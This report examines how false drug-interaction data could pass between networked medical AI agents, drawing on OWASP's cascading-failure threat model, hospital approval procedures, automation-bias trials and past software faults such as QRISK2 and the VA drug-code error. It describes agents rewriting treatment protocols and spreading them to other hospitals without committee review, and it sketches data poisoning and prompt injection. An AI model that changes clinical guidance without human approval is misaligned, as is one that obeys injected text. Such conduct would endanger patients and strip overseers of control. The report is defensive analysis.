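# How Wrong Clinical Guidance Could Spread Through Networked Medical AI Agents Without Human Review

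## The scenario and the hospital systems it involves

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians warnings, reminders or recommendations about a particular patient. The idea goes back to the 1970s, and its most familiar form today is the warning that appears when a doctor is about to order two drugs that are dangerous together. The doctor then decides what to do. AI agents, which use a language model to plan steps, operate software tools and act towards a goal, are now beginning to work with the same information. They can act without a doctor's approval unless their designers require it. One agent could therefore accept a false statement about a drug, turn it into treatment guidance and send that guidance to agents at other hospitals before any person had checked it.

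The best-known version of this hazard comes from computer security rather than medicine. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit organisation that publishes ranked lists of software weaknesses, and in 2025 it was preparing one for AI agents. Henderson and Nagpal, in *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, OWASP's first public draft of the entry on failures that travel between agents, imagined a healthcare case. A malicious update corrupts the drug-interaction database that a pharmacy agent consults. A treatment-planning agent relies on the corrupted data and changes treatment protocols. A care-coordination agent sends the changed protocols to other hospitals, and the agents there adopt them without human review, meaning a check by a qualified person who can reject a change before it takes effect. (Ordinarily a hospital committee would have to approve such a change.)

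OWASP (2025) published the final list on December 9, 2025, with cascading failures as its eighth entry, ASI08. The healthcare case is probably still in the published entry. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*, a summary of the entry, lists "healthcare protocol propagation" as an example, and Adversa AI's *Cascading failures in agentic AI* describes the same sequence without crediting OWASP. Both firms sell AI security, and neither summary is good evidence for the entry's exact wording.

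Whatever its final wording, the case is an illustration and is not based on a real incident, hospital or measurement. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, tied six of the ten entries to a named event. One was EchoLeak, in which hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. They insisted that none of the ten risks was theoretical, but their evidence falls short for at least the entry on cascading failures, where they offered one sentence about false signals and no event.

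OWASP (2025) credited more than 100 contributors to the list, and its review board included people from the US standards institute NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. But the expertise was in software security. *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by the list's co-lead (Sotiropoulos, 2026), names some of the organisations that OWASP consulted. They include two banks (ABN AMRO and JPMorgan), Airbus and the pest-control company Rentokil, but no hospital. The sequence may still be realistic, but its medical details need checking against how hospitals work.

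### Records, rules and agents

An electronic health record holds a patient's diagnoses, test results, allergies and current drugs. Clinicians request drugs and tests through a connected order-entry system, and most clinical decision support software works inside these two systems. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) divides this software into a base of rules and data, an engine that applies the rules to one patient's details, and a screen that shows the clinician the result. The rules are usually IF-THEN statements that a programmer can read. Systems that use machine learning instead of written rules were not yet widely used when the review came out.

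For drug warnings, much of the knowledge base is a drug-interaction database, which other software consults. It is a maintained list of drug pairs that are harmful together, with a severity and some advice for each. Many hospitals license theirs from an outside supplier. Sutton and colleagues cite a figure that up to 65% of inpatients are exposed to at least one potentially harmful combination. Systems vary a good deal in which pairs trigger a warning and how the warning appears, but systems in the UK, Belgium and Korea have all adopted, to varying degrees, a list of high-priority interactions that a US government office developed.

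A treatment protocol is a hospital's standing rule for treating a given condition. Hospitals often build it into their software as an order set, a ready-made group of orders that a clinician can accept together. A protocol can also take the form of a prompt. In one intensive care unit described in the same review, software prompted nurses to measure blood glucose at times set by a local protocol, which took account of the patient's characteristics and earlier readings, and episodes of low blood sugar became less frequent. The step from database to protocol matters so much in the OWASP scenario because a protocol sets the default for every patient with the condition, whereas an interaction warning concerns one order for one patient.

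Software that acts on drug rules automatically predates AI agents, and it can do better than people. Heidelberg hospital found that one in five of its drug substitutions was incorrect when it switched inpatients to drugs on its own list. It then wrote a switching algorithm that could handle 91.6% of 202 consultations automatically and without error. Unlike that algorithm, which follows fixed steps, an AI agent chooses its steps. OWASP's first report on agentic threats describes agents splitting a goal into smaller tasks, working through them in order and criticising their own earlier output, sometimes in long workflows with no human interaction.

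In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages or share data to complete a task. The pharmacy, treatment-planning and care-coordination agents in the scenario form such a system, and each has its own role. Sotiropoulos distinguishes systems in which a central agent assigns the work from distributed ones, in which agents from different organisations interact over the internet. The last step of the scenario requires a distributed system.

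Standard interfaces make these connections possible. The standards body Health Level Seven (HL7) publishes formats for health data, including FHIR, which lets one program request a patient's current drug list from another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and databases, and Agent2Agent (A2A) carries messages between agents. These standards specify the form of a message but do not check whether its content is true, so a correctly formatted FHIR message can contain a false severity. Adversa AI makes the same point with prices, noting that a misplaced decimal point passes a format check because the result is still a number.

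### One drug pair, from database entry to order

Warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has well-known interactions with several antibiotics, including co-trimoxazole, which doctors often use for urinary infections. One of co-trimoxazole's ingredients, sulfamethoxazole, inhibits CYP2C9, the liver enzyme that breaks down the more potent of warfarin's two forms. The body then clears warfarin more slowly, so if the patient keeps taking the usual dose, the drug builds up over several days and the blood takes longer to clot. Doctors monitor clotting with a blood test called the INR. For most patients on warfarin, the result should be between 2 and 3. A result well above that range means a real danger of serious bleeding.

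The database entry for this pair holds a code for each drug, a high severity rating, a line on the mechanism and a line of advice. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat comes in with a urinary infection, and the doctor orders co-trimoxazole. The software reads the patient's current drugs from the health record, finds warfarin and looks up the pair. It then applies a rule roughly like this: IF the patient is taking warfarin, AND the new order is for co-trimoxazole, AND the severity of the pair reaches the hospital's threshold, THEN interrupt the order and show the advice. The doctor then either picks a different antibiotic or keeps co-trimoxazole, lowers the warfarin dose and repeats the INR test within a few days.

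If the entry's severity field is changed to harmless, the lookup still finds the drug pair in the database. Only the last condition of the rule fails, so the rule does not trigger, and the doctor sees the same screen as for any two safe drugs.

The threshold exists to prevent what Sutton and colleagues describe as alert fatigue, in which clinicians who are interrupted for every trivial interaction learn to dismiss warnings, including important ones. But it also means that one field determines whether a person is told of the danger at all.

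Real systems have also failed to alert doctors without any tampering. One hospital's software reminded doctors to vaccinate patients whose spleen had been removed, and it looked for the operation in each patient's problem list. The operation was missing from that list for 71% of the patients whose records mentioned a splenectomy, so it could not trigger the reminder. To a doctor, this failure looks the same as the one in the warfarin example, but the causes differ. The hospital's rule was correct but the patient data was incomplete, whereas in the warfarin example the patient data is complete and the medical knowledge is wrong.

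With warfarin, people would have a fair chance of catching the error. Pharmacists learn this interaction early, and an INR test might show the effect before the patient bled. They would have much less evidence of an error involving an obscure pair of drugs with no routine blood test.

The wrong field can do more harm when a treatment-planning agent uses the database than when a doctor does. The doctor would only miss a warning, but an agent revising the protocol for urinary infections could read the entry itself, which states that the two drugs are safe together. It might then delete the line that keeps patients on warfarin away from co-trimoxazole. If a care-coordination agent sent out the new protocol, it could easily leave out the database entry that the change was based on.

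The OWASP scenario leaves out the receiving hospital's own interaction database. If that database is sound, the old warning will still appear when someone there orders co-trimoxazole for a patient on warfarin. Something else must also go wrong for the harm to reach that patient. The database might have taken in the same bad update, or the hospital's agent or a doctor might treat the new protocol as a reason to override the warning. Each of these is plausible, but harm would require at least one more failure than the scenario describes.

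### Where the error starts and how far it gets

OWASP's draft begins with an attacker, but the wrong severity could also come from an honest mistake or from model invention (usually called hallucination). An editor at the database supplier could pick the wrong line from a menu, or a conversion between two coding systems could drop the field. A language model asked to summarise the evidence on the pair could also produce a statement that no source contains.

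Malicious change covers several techniques. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data that a model is trained on, retrieves or remembers. The OWASP scenario is an example if the pharmacy agent retrieves its facts from the corrupted database. In prompt injection, an attacker tries to change what a model does by placing text in the data it reads, for example an instruction in a document to disregard interactions with warfarin. Adversa AI lists six kinds of fault that can start a cascade, and they fit the same division fairly well. Corrupted tools, poisoned memory and prompt injection are attacks, settings that drift and models that get worse after retraining are usually mistakes, and hallucination is invention.

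The origin of the wrong guidance matters to whoever has to repair the damage, though not to the patient on warfarin. A supplier that finds an honest mistake can send its customers a correction. An attacker may attack again, and will probably have chosen a value that looks ordinary. An invented claim may have no upstream source to correct, so someone has to find the agent that produced it and every document it went into. That requires provenance, a record of where a piece of guidance came from, which version it is and what was derived from it.

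Whatever its origin, the error must pass through three stages to cause the disaster in the scenario. The first is entry, when a false statement gets into something an agent reads. The second is acceptance, when an agent treats the statement as true and bases guidance on it. The third is spread, when other agents or hospitals adopt that guidance. An error can stop at any of these stages. A wrong severity rating might sit in a database for a year without any agent using it, or it might make one hospital's protocol wrong and spread no further.

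OWASP's category, ASI08, is mostly about the later stages. Adversa AI quotes a passage saying that it concerns the propagation and amplification of faults "rather than their origin", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts the same idea of a single fault that compounds across agents. Sotiropoulos's cyber-defence example for the entry also leaves the origin open. A detection agent reports an attack that isn't happening, either because it hallucinated or because somebody planted the alert, and other agents treat the report as authoritative and shut down healthy systems. For medical agents, *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) places the problem at the point where one agent accepts another's error as trusted input.

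*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures with 451 records inside OWASP's scope, has separate codes for how a fault enters a system and how it spreads. One code covers a hostile or tampered component, such as a dataset or an update, and another covers a fault that travels beyond its origin. The OWASP scenario would get both. The supplier's mistake with the menu involved no tampering, so it would get only the code for spread, and only if the error travelled.

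The registry has another code for cases in which a person relies too heavily on an agent's wrong output and carries out the harmful action themselves. The tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking is called automation bias. Because of it, a clinician in the chain can still accept wrong guidance, for example by formally reviewing a changed order set but clicking through it without checking the changes.

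An error can spread in two ways. In relay spread, one hospital's agent adopts the error and passes it on to agents at other hospitals, as the care-coordination agent does in OWASP's draft. In shared-source spread, many hospitals receive the error at once from the same supplier, database or model, without any agent having to pass it on. The two can look alike from outside. If forty hospitals have the same wrong severity rating for the interaction between warfarin and co-trimoxazole, one bad release from a common supplier would explain all forty, and without provenance records nobody could tell whether agents had played any part.

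## How people approve a change to treatment guidance

In OWASP's scenario, agents at other hospitals adopt a changed protocol without human review. As an example of the review they would skip, suppose a doctor wants to change a hospital's order set for urinary infections by deleting the line that rules out co-trimoxazole for patients on warfarin.

### From proposal to release

The change starts with a written request. Houston Methodist's *Order Set Submission Checklist* (2025), which a group of Texas hospitals uses, would require the doctor to describe the effect on patient safety, attach supporting evidence and list the committees that had approved the change, with dates. In Manitoba, the request goes to the order set's authors, ideally a doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist. Shared Health's draft *Provincial Clinical Order Set Development and Approval Process* (2023) has them decide how many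 experts to consult, based on the size of the change. This could be a weak point, because deleting one line looks like a small edit.

Clinicians and pharmacists then examine the content. In Nova Scotia, specialists comment on each order set through an online tool, according to Nova Scotia Health's *Developing and Approving Order Sets for OPOR-CIS* (2023). Laboratory, imaging, pharmacy and policy staff compare it with the province's drug list and accreditation standards, and sometimes ask provincial representatives for a further review. Manitoba's draft calls for a pharmacist to review any order set containing drugs, separately from its authors. It also recommends a second pharmacy review for high-alert drugs, which are the most likely to cause serious harm if someone makes a mistake. Hospitals usually classify warfarin as high-alert, so a pharmacist who knows the interaction would probably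 stop the change at this step.

A committee makes the formal decision. In American hospitals this is often the pharmacy and therapeutics (P&T) committee, which *A review of American pharmacy* describes as a medical and pharmacy group that manages the list of approved drugs and oversees medication guidelines, order sets and care pathways. Houston Methodist requires approval from physicians and nurses for every order set, from pharmacy if the set includes drugs, and from quality or regulatory groups in areas such as sepsis and stroke. In Nova Scotia's working group, the health authorities' representatives vote, and the team responsible for the new record system attends without a vote. Manitoba's draft leaves open whether provincial approval can replace approval by each site's chief medical officer.

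These committees sometimes refuse part of a proposal. *The Effect of Regimen Frequency Simplification on Provider Order Generation* describes a Korean hospital's plan to simplify its default dosing times, partly by merging "30 min after meals" (1,261 drugs) and "right after meals" (123 drugs) into "after meals". The project team reviewed the changes first, and specialists from six departments then verified them. The P&T committee made the final decision and allowed no changes for cancer drugs or drugs that suppress the immune system.

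Analysts build the change into the hospital's software only after it is approved. In Nova Scotia, the specialists validate the approved order set before the software company Oracle Health builds it, and the company and the project team both test the result. A table in the patient-safety magazine PSQH recommends building and testing new decision support outside the live system, releasing it to a limited group and keeping an audit trail. In Manitoba, the people who wrote the order set must approve the electronic version in writing before anyone sets a release date. They review the order set every one to three years, or earlier if new information appears.

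Anyone in this sequence can hold up the change. The specialists, the pharmacist and the committee can ask whether warfarin and co-trimoxazole are safe together, but the people who test the software mostly check that it matches what the committee approved. If the committee approves a false statement, careful testing will ensure that the software reproduces it exactly. Faulty decision support has reached patients despite processes like this one.

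The process usually takes months. *Pharmacists as Interprofessional Collaborators and Leaders through Clinical Pathways* describes a team that spent six months developing order sets for the 15 most common diagnoses on its medical wards. In *Developing user-friendly ambulatory referrals*, a single order set for referrals to stomach and bowel specialists took about eight months to build. More ambitious tools can take years. *Deploying Clinical Decision Support for Familial Hypercholesterolemia* describes about four years of work, with 15 groups of stakeholders, on software that flags an inherited form of high cholesterol. In *Challenges and insights from implementing clinical decision support systems for radiologic imaging*, the team expected to introduce its tool in two months but took 26.

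All of these were new projects. Deleting one line should be much quicker, but it may still have to wait for a meeting. In *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings*, the committee that approved significant changes to a cancer centre's alert system met monthly. Hospitals also make exceptions for urgent cases. Houston Methodist has a "break-fix" category for faults that threaten safety, and Manitoba's draft allows other forms of permission in exceptional circumstances.

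Slow approval is also risky because clinicians may build what they need themselves. *Teams, Tools, Processes and Resources to Manage Oncologic Clinical Decision Support* reports that City of Hope, an American cancer-care group, surveyed its clinicians and pharmacists about the time they spent building treatment orders missing from its system. Houston Methodist's checklist includes considering whether a doctor could save a personal preference instead of changing the shared order set. Fewer people check a personal version, but an error in it would affect only that doctor's patients.

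### Database updates

Changes to order sets generally require human approval, but a drug-interaction database changes by a different route. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* reports that most US hospitals installed a commercial database and could then decide which of its alerts to use. The programmes that certified record systems did not assess those choices, because testing every hospital's version would have been impractical.

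A hospital's drug warnings can change greatly when it switches database suppliers, as happened at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. The hospital used a database with monthly updates until May 2019, when it switched to a cheaper one with weekly updates. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared the warnings in its emergency department before and after the switch. The share of orders for one sodium bicarbonate product that triggered a warning rose from 0.1% to 57.5%. For ketorolac, a painkiller, the share fell from 62.2% to 8.3%. Of the 296 drugs that doctors ordered often in both periods, 192 triggered warnings more frequently after the switch. The drugs were the same, so most of the difference probably came from the data.

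Few hospitals probably have the staff to inspect every changed entry before it takes effect, given that the two Seoul databases covered 3,605 and 6,282 drugs for interactions alone. The order-set procedures in Houston, Nova Scotia and Manitoba do not include such a check. More likely, a pharmacist and an analyst load the update, test that the software still works and adjust which alerts appear.

People can inspect guidance more closely when it covers a narrow field. *Development and Implementation of In-House Pharmacogenomic Testing Program* describes a committee, modelled on a P&T committee, that oversees advice on how patients' genes affect their response to drugs. Its members can modify advice taken from an outside database and review earlier reports whenever that database has a critical update.

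A P&T committee might approve a rule that interrupts any order with a high-severity interaction. Approving the rule does not mean approving the severity rating of each drug pair, which comes from the supplier. If an update marked warfarin and co-trimoxazole as harmless together, it would switch off the warning for that pair without changing the committee's rule. The doctor would still approve the patient's order, but without seeing that warning.

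Approving a rule can also decide many individual orders in advance. At Community Health Network (2024), an American hospital group, patients must supply their own herbal products if these are not on the approved list. If a patient cannot, a pharmacist cancels the order under a protocol that the P&T committee approved. An agent could apply the same protocol, and the hospital could then fairly say that people had approved the rule, even though nobody had looked at the particular order.

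In the OWASP scenario, the corrupted database could reach the pharmacy agent without anyone bypassing a hospital check, because many hospitals probably don't check individual entries. The supplier's editors may check them, but a malicious update could be inserted after they finish. The scenario clearly departs from normal practice later, when the treatment-planning agent rewrites the protocol without a committee.

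### How often people catch wrong advice

Doctors in some hospitals override most drug warnings. In the Seoul emergency department, they went ahead with the order after 60.8% of warnings under the old database and 67.4% under the new one. These rates cover all kinds of drug warnings, including those about doses and allergies. They may be partly due to the warnings' design, a line of text that did not interrupt the doctor's work.

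Jung and colleagues did not judge how many overrides were right, and a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors were careless. A doctor who keeps co-trimoxazole but adjusts the warfarin dose has overridden the warning for a good reason. The content of a warning may also affect whether doctors override it. For ketorolac, the override rate fell from 82.2% to 52.4% after the switch, when most of its warnings were about drugs that should not be given together rather than about the dose. Overriding can protect patients from a bad warning, but it can't help when the database has removed a good one.

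In most hospitals, a pharmacist reviews the order after the doctor signs it and before the drug reaches the patient. This check can catch wrong doses, duplicate drugs and interactions that the doctor missed. Sutton and colleagues suggest that some doctors depend on this review when they respond poorly to warnings. But the pharmacist's software may use the same interaction database as the doctor's. If it does, one wrong severity rating in that database could remove both the doctor's warning and the pharmacist's, and the pharmacist would have to recognize the interaction from memory.

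Recent trials have tested whether doctors notice when a language model gives them wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ordinary suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Doctors offered the ordinary suggestions scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong suggestion was probably larger.

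A visible signal of doubt can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the method relies on the other models not sharing the error, and the light could well be green if all the models consulted the same corrupted drug database.

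Citations can make doctors more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But doctors who began with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the model kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the model's answer, and in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

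Those numbers are small, and the doctors judged for themselves whether a citation gave support, so those who were already wavering may have been more likely to say it did. The result is still worrying for protocol review, where proposals normally arrive with evidence attached. An agent's proposal that cited the corrupted database entry could look better supported than one that cited nothing.

The format of the advice also affects how often doctors follow it when it is wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, doctors followed wrong diagnoses 25% to 31% of the time when the model gave its standard output, and 63% to 80% of the time when it gave a list of possible diagnoses with a wrong one first. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small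 pilot mostly with nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748).

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* comes closer to the drug scenario, although the AI system it used was not a language model. When the system wrongly classified patients as highly sensitive to a drug, doctors gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective in them. The doctors' general attitude to AI made no detectable difference.

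Some evidence is more favourable to doctors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which convincing explanations of wrong answers reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while doctors' accuracy held steady. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' referrals to specialists. An analysis of the doctors' notes could not reliably distinguish doctors who had the chatbot's help from those who did not, which suggests that the doctors were not copying its conclusions.

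Results from working clinics are mixed too. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 consultations at 16 Kenyan clinics that used GPT-4o in 2024. Physician reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them. Clinicians appeared to adopt this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. Follow-up found no patients who had been harmed. The tool also removed a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 consultations, so switching it off would not necessarily have made patients safer.

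People also reject good advice. In the randomised trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs in which a language model had flagged a serious problem. The panel judged 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions justified in 284 cases. A reviewer who rejected most changes would stop many errors but also block corrections that patients needed.

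None of these studies had a committee review a changed protocol. A committee has more time than a doctor with six cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, and several members would have to miss the same error for it to pass. But they may all read the same summary with the same citations, which would make their votes less independent than they appear. Human review would probably stop the warfarin change, but it is much less certain that it would stop a similar change to guidance on an obscure drug pair.

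The table compares a protocol change that people approve with one that an agent makes alone. The entries for the agent are inferences about the OWASP scenario, not measurements from a hospital.

| | Change that people approve | Change that an agent makes alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Often months for a new order set; urgent faults can take a faster route | Possibly seconds or minutes after the agent reads the new data |
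| **Independent checks** | Several, including specialists, a pharmacist and a committee, though they may share the same evidence | None unless the designers require one; a second agent that reads the same database adds little |
| **Accountability** | A named requester and named committees | Unclear, because no person made the decision |
| **Record kept** | At Houston Methodist, the request, the evidence, and the committees' names and approval dates | Possibly a detailed log, but the source entry may not travel with the protocol |
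| **Ease of reversal** | The authors know what changed, but under Shared Health's draft a correction goes through much of the approval process again | Quick at one hospital that kept the old version; much harder after other hospitals adopt the change |

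## How errors in ordinary decision-support software have spread

Errors in ordinary clinical software have reached thousands of clinics and hospitals without any AI agent involved. The causes were mostly mundane. Often, someone had changed a code in one system but not in another. Some of the errors lasted for years.

### A wrong heart-risk score in 2,600 practices

QRISK2 is an algorithm that estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. British GPs use the result to help decide whether to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The software company TPP built a QRISK2 calculator into SystmOne, its record system for GP practices.

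The calculator could fill in its own form from the patient's record, but it had to translate between SystmOne's clinical codes and QRISK2's. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that the tool lacked some codes from the start and that translation mistakes made the problem worse. A condition that a doctor had recorded correctly might therefore not count towards the score. GPs who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves got the right answer, as did anyone who used the public web version.

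The fault spread almost entirely from a shared source, because every practice got it from the same supplier. TPP estimated that it affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Some of the errors dated from 2009.

TPP identified the fault in the cardiovascular risk calculator in April 2016, according to NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017). But Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported GP leaders as saying that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before that. GPs received lists of affected patients on April 29. TPP disabled the calculator only in May, on the orders of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). An MHRA statement confirmed on June 9, 2016 that the problem had been fixed.

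The MHRA considered the overall risk to patients low. Risk scores had been too high for some people and too low for others, usually slightly, so the main danger was to patients near a treatment threshold. National guidance recommended considering a statin above a 10% risk (the threshold was 20% until 2014). TPP expected only a "handful" of patients to need another appointment. In a letter reproduced in Pulse's *In full*, NHS England still ranked four groups for review, starting with people not on statins whose risk had risen from below 20% to 20% or more.

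Neither the regulator's statement nor the letter mentions a patient known to have been harmed, but such harm would be very hard to find. The new scores used each patient's current data, so part of any change could come from the patient getting older. The problem was worse for patients already on statins, because the drug had lowered their cholesterol and no one could work out what their untreated score should have been.

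The software was working again about two months after TPP identified the fault, but reviewing the affected patients took much longer. Some had moved to practices with other record systems, so a national data agency had to trace them and send their new practices the old score and a new one. In February 2017, NHS England began paying practices £6.50 for each affected patient they reviewed, using money from TPP. That programme ran until the end of October, more than 16 months after the fix.

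### Wrong drug codes sent between veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began replacing its record system in October 2020. By 2023, five sites used the new system from Oracle Health, and 166 medical centres still used the old one. Veterans can use any VA hospital, so the two systems share information through a central repository in which every drug has its own number. When a doctor at an older site orders a drug, the software fetches the numbers of the patient's other drugs from the repository and checks the new order against them.

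Some of those numbers were wrong. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) traced the fault to Oracle Health's code for sending prescriptions to the repository. The fault affected prescriptions that the VA's mail-order pharmacy processed in groups of two or more. Patients received the right drugs, and the new system's records were correct, but sites still on the older system saw a different drug listed.

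For example, if a patient's warfarin reached the repository under another drug's number, an older site would check co-trimoxazole against that other drug. The warning about warfarin would not appear, even though the site's interaction database and rules were sound. The doctor might instead get a warning about a drug the patient had never taken.

The fault came to light on March 31, 2023, when staff at an older site saw an interaction alert for two drugs that do not interact. VA specialists found the cause the same day, and Oracle Health installed a patch on April 7. By then the new sites had been sending wrong numbers for more than 29 months. Oracle Health had tested the connection under a VA plan that checked whether data reached the repository, but not whether it was accurate when an older site read it.

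About 120,000 patients had wrong data in the repository, and some 67,000 of them had received prescriptions at older sites. The investigation then found other transmission faults, including missing and duplicate prescriptions. The VA couldn't tell whom these had affected, so it classed everyone with a prescription or a recorded allergy at a new site as at risk, which came to about 250,000 people. (The report's conclusion says that all of them had received care at an older site, but the VA's definition did not require that.)

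The VA did not know whether the wrong numbers had harmed any of the 67,000, but the inspectors described one patient whose care suffered because of inaccurate medication data. The patient needed daily prednisone to replace a hormone, but the latest prescription did not appear in the data that a pharmacist at an older site checked before admission. A nurse practitioner then got a false interaction warning about another drug and overrode it. No one ordered prednisone. On the fifth day the patient, by then confused and faint, told a nurse about the missing drug and found the prescription on a phone. An emergency room supplied the prednisone, and the patient returned that evening.

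The patch corrected only new prescriptions. Doctors and pharmacists at the older sites were supposed to check interactions by hand for patients from the new sites, but VA leaders had no way to confirm that staff had received the instructions. In November 2023 the VA's pharmacy council withdrew its request for corrected data because the old prescriptions would all expire by April 2024.

In November 2024, the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation to notify patients. It closed the recommendation to correct the data in February 2025 and the one to look for harm in May 2025. Closing these recommendations took much longer than the one-week software repair, though the VA may have finished some of the work earlier.

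The VA case falls between the two kinds of spread. It resembles relay spread because the wrong numbers moved with individual patients from one hospital to another, but they all came through one faulty connection. No hospital adopted a false rule or passed one on.

### Reminders that stopped working

Most documented malfunctions are local and much smaller. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One involved amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid gland. The hospital's software reminded doctors to test the thyroid of patients who took it. When the drug's internal code changed in another system, the reminder stopped because its rule still looked for the old code.

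A change like this may stop a reminder gradually. If existing prescriptions keep the old code, the reminder continues for those patients and is missing only for new ones, so the total number of reminders falls slowly as people come off the drug. Staff would then see no sudden drop to show that something had broken.

Another of the four was a reminder to test children for lead, which stopped after someone accidentally edited its rule. Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software, and 27 of the 29 who responded had seen at least one malfunction. AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, a US government summary of the study, adds that most had seen one in the previous year. That proportion is rough, because the sample was small and officers who had seen a malfunction may have been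 more likely to reply. But *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar faults across different organisations and record systems. Updates to code sets, software upgrades and moving rules between computing environments were recurring problems.

*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) gives a better idea of how often this happens. The researchers reviewed five years of counts for 226 alerts at an Oregon hospital and found suspicious patterns in 21. They confirmed four as malfunctions, cleared eight and could not classify the other nine. The hospital's users and analysts had not noticed any of the four.

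In one case, a hospital wanted doctors to order the blood thinner enoxaparin through a particular order set. Its analysts created a dummy entry for the drug that triggered an alert sending doctors to the order set. During routine maintenance in 2015, a new drug list included the real entry instead. Doctors picked the real entry, and the alert, which had usually appeared at least 60 times a month, appeared fewer than ten times a month. In another case, staff switched off a flu-vaccine reminder after each season and twice forgot to switch it back on.

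At this rate, a hospital with 200 such alerts could expect one or two malfunctions a year, and more if some of the nine unclassified cases were real. The estimate does not cover drug-interaction warnings because the study excluded alerts that depended on an outside supplier's data.

Accurate updates can also disable a warning. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which software did not account for how a patient takes a drug. One hospital had an alert suggesting treatment for smokers who were not already taking a drug to help them quit. The alert relied on a list of ingredients that included varenicline, then available only as a tablet to help people quit smoking. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The drug database correctly added the spray, which was then automatically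 included in the hospital's list of stop-smoking drugs. Smokers who used the spray for their eyes no longer triggered the alert.

Several organisations had a similar fault with timolol, a beta-blocker that glaucoma patients take as eye drops. Alerts that should have suggested a beta-blocker for heart patients did not appear if the patient used the drops. Another organisation had set its software to ignore duplicate drugs taken by different routes. That is sensible for a shampoo and a tablet, but the software also gave no warning when a doctor added an injected blood thinner to an oral one.

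The other six cases had the opposite error, such as advice to monitor drug levels in patients who only used eye drops. The paper does not report how many patients any of the nine faults affected or whether those patients were harmed.

### Replacing a whole database

Samsung Medical Center in Seoul lost some drug warnings when it changed its database supplier in 2019, although nothing malfunctioned. The old database had warnings for 5,208 drugs that could be dangerous with particular diseases and for 467 that could duplicate another treatment. The new one had neither kind of warning, but it covered more drugs for allergies (2,341, up from 261) and for interactions.

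In the study by Jung and colleagues, the share of emergency department orders that triggered a warning rose only slightly, from 12.6% to 14.1%, but the rates for some drugs changed much more. A manager who watched only the overall rate would have missed these changes. Warnings for the allergy drug chlorpheniramine fell from 25.6% of orders to 0.2%, and those for injected scopolamine, which relieves cramps, fell from 18.6% to 0.1%. Doctors often avoid both drugs in older patients, and the new database seemed to have fewer rules about age, which may explain the drop.

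Doctors' orders also changed, though it is hard to attribute this to the database. Orders for the painkiller propacetamol fell from 15,098 to 2,070 while its warning rate rose from 26.7% to 62.4%, so the warnings may have discouraged doctors from ordering it. But orders for ranitidine tablets, a stomach drug, fell from 11,279 to 1,286 even though their warning rate halved. Korea had suspended ranitidine in September 2019 because of a contaminant, and doctors appear to have switched to famotidine. A before-and-after comparison at one hospital can't separate influences like these, and the study did not measure harm to patients.

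### Why a missing warning is harder to notice

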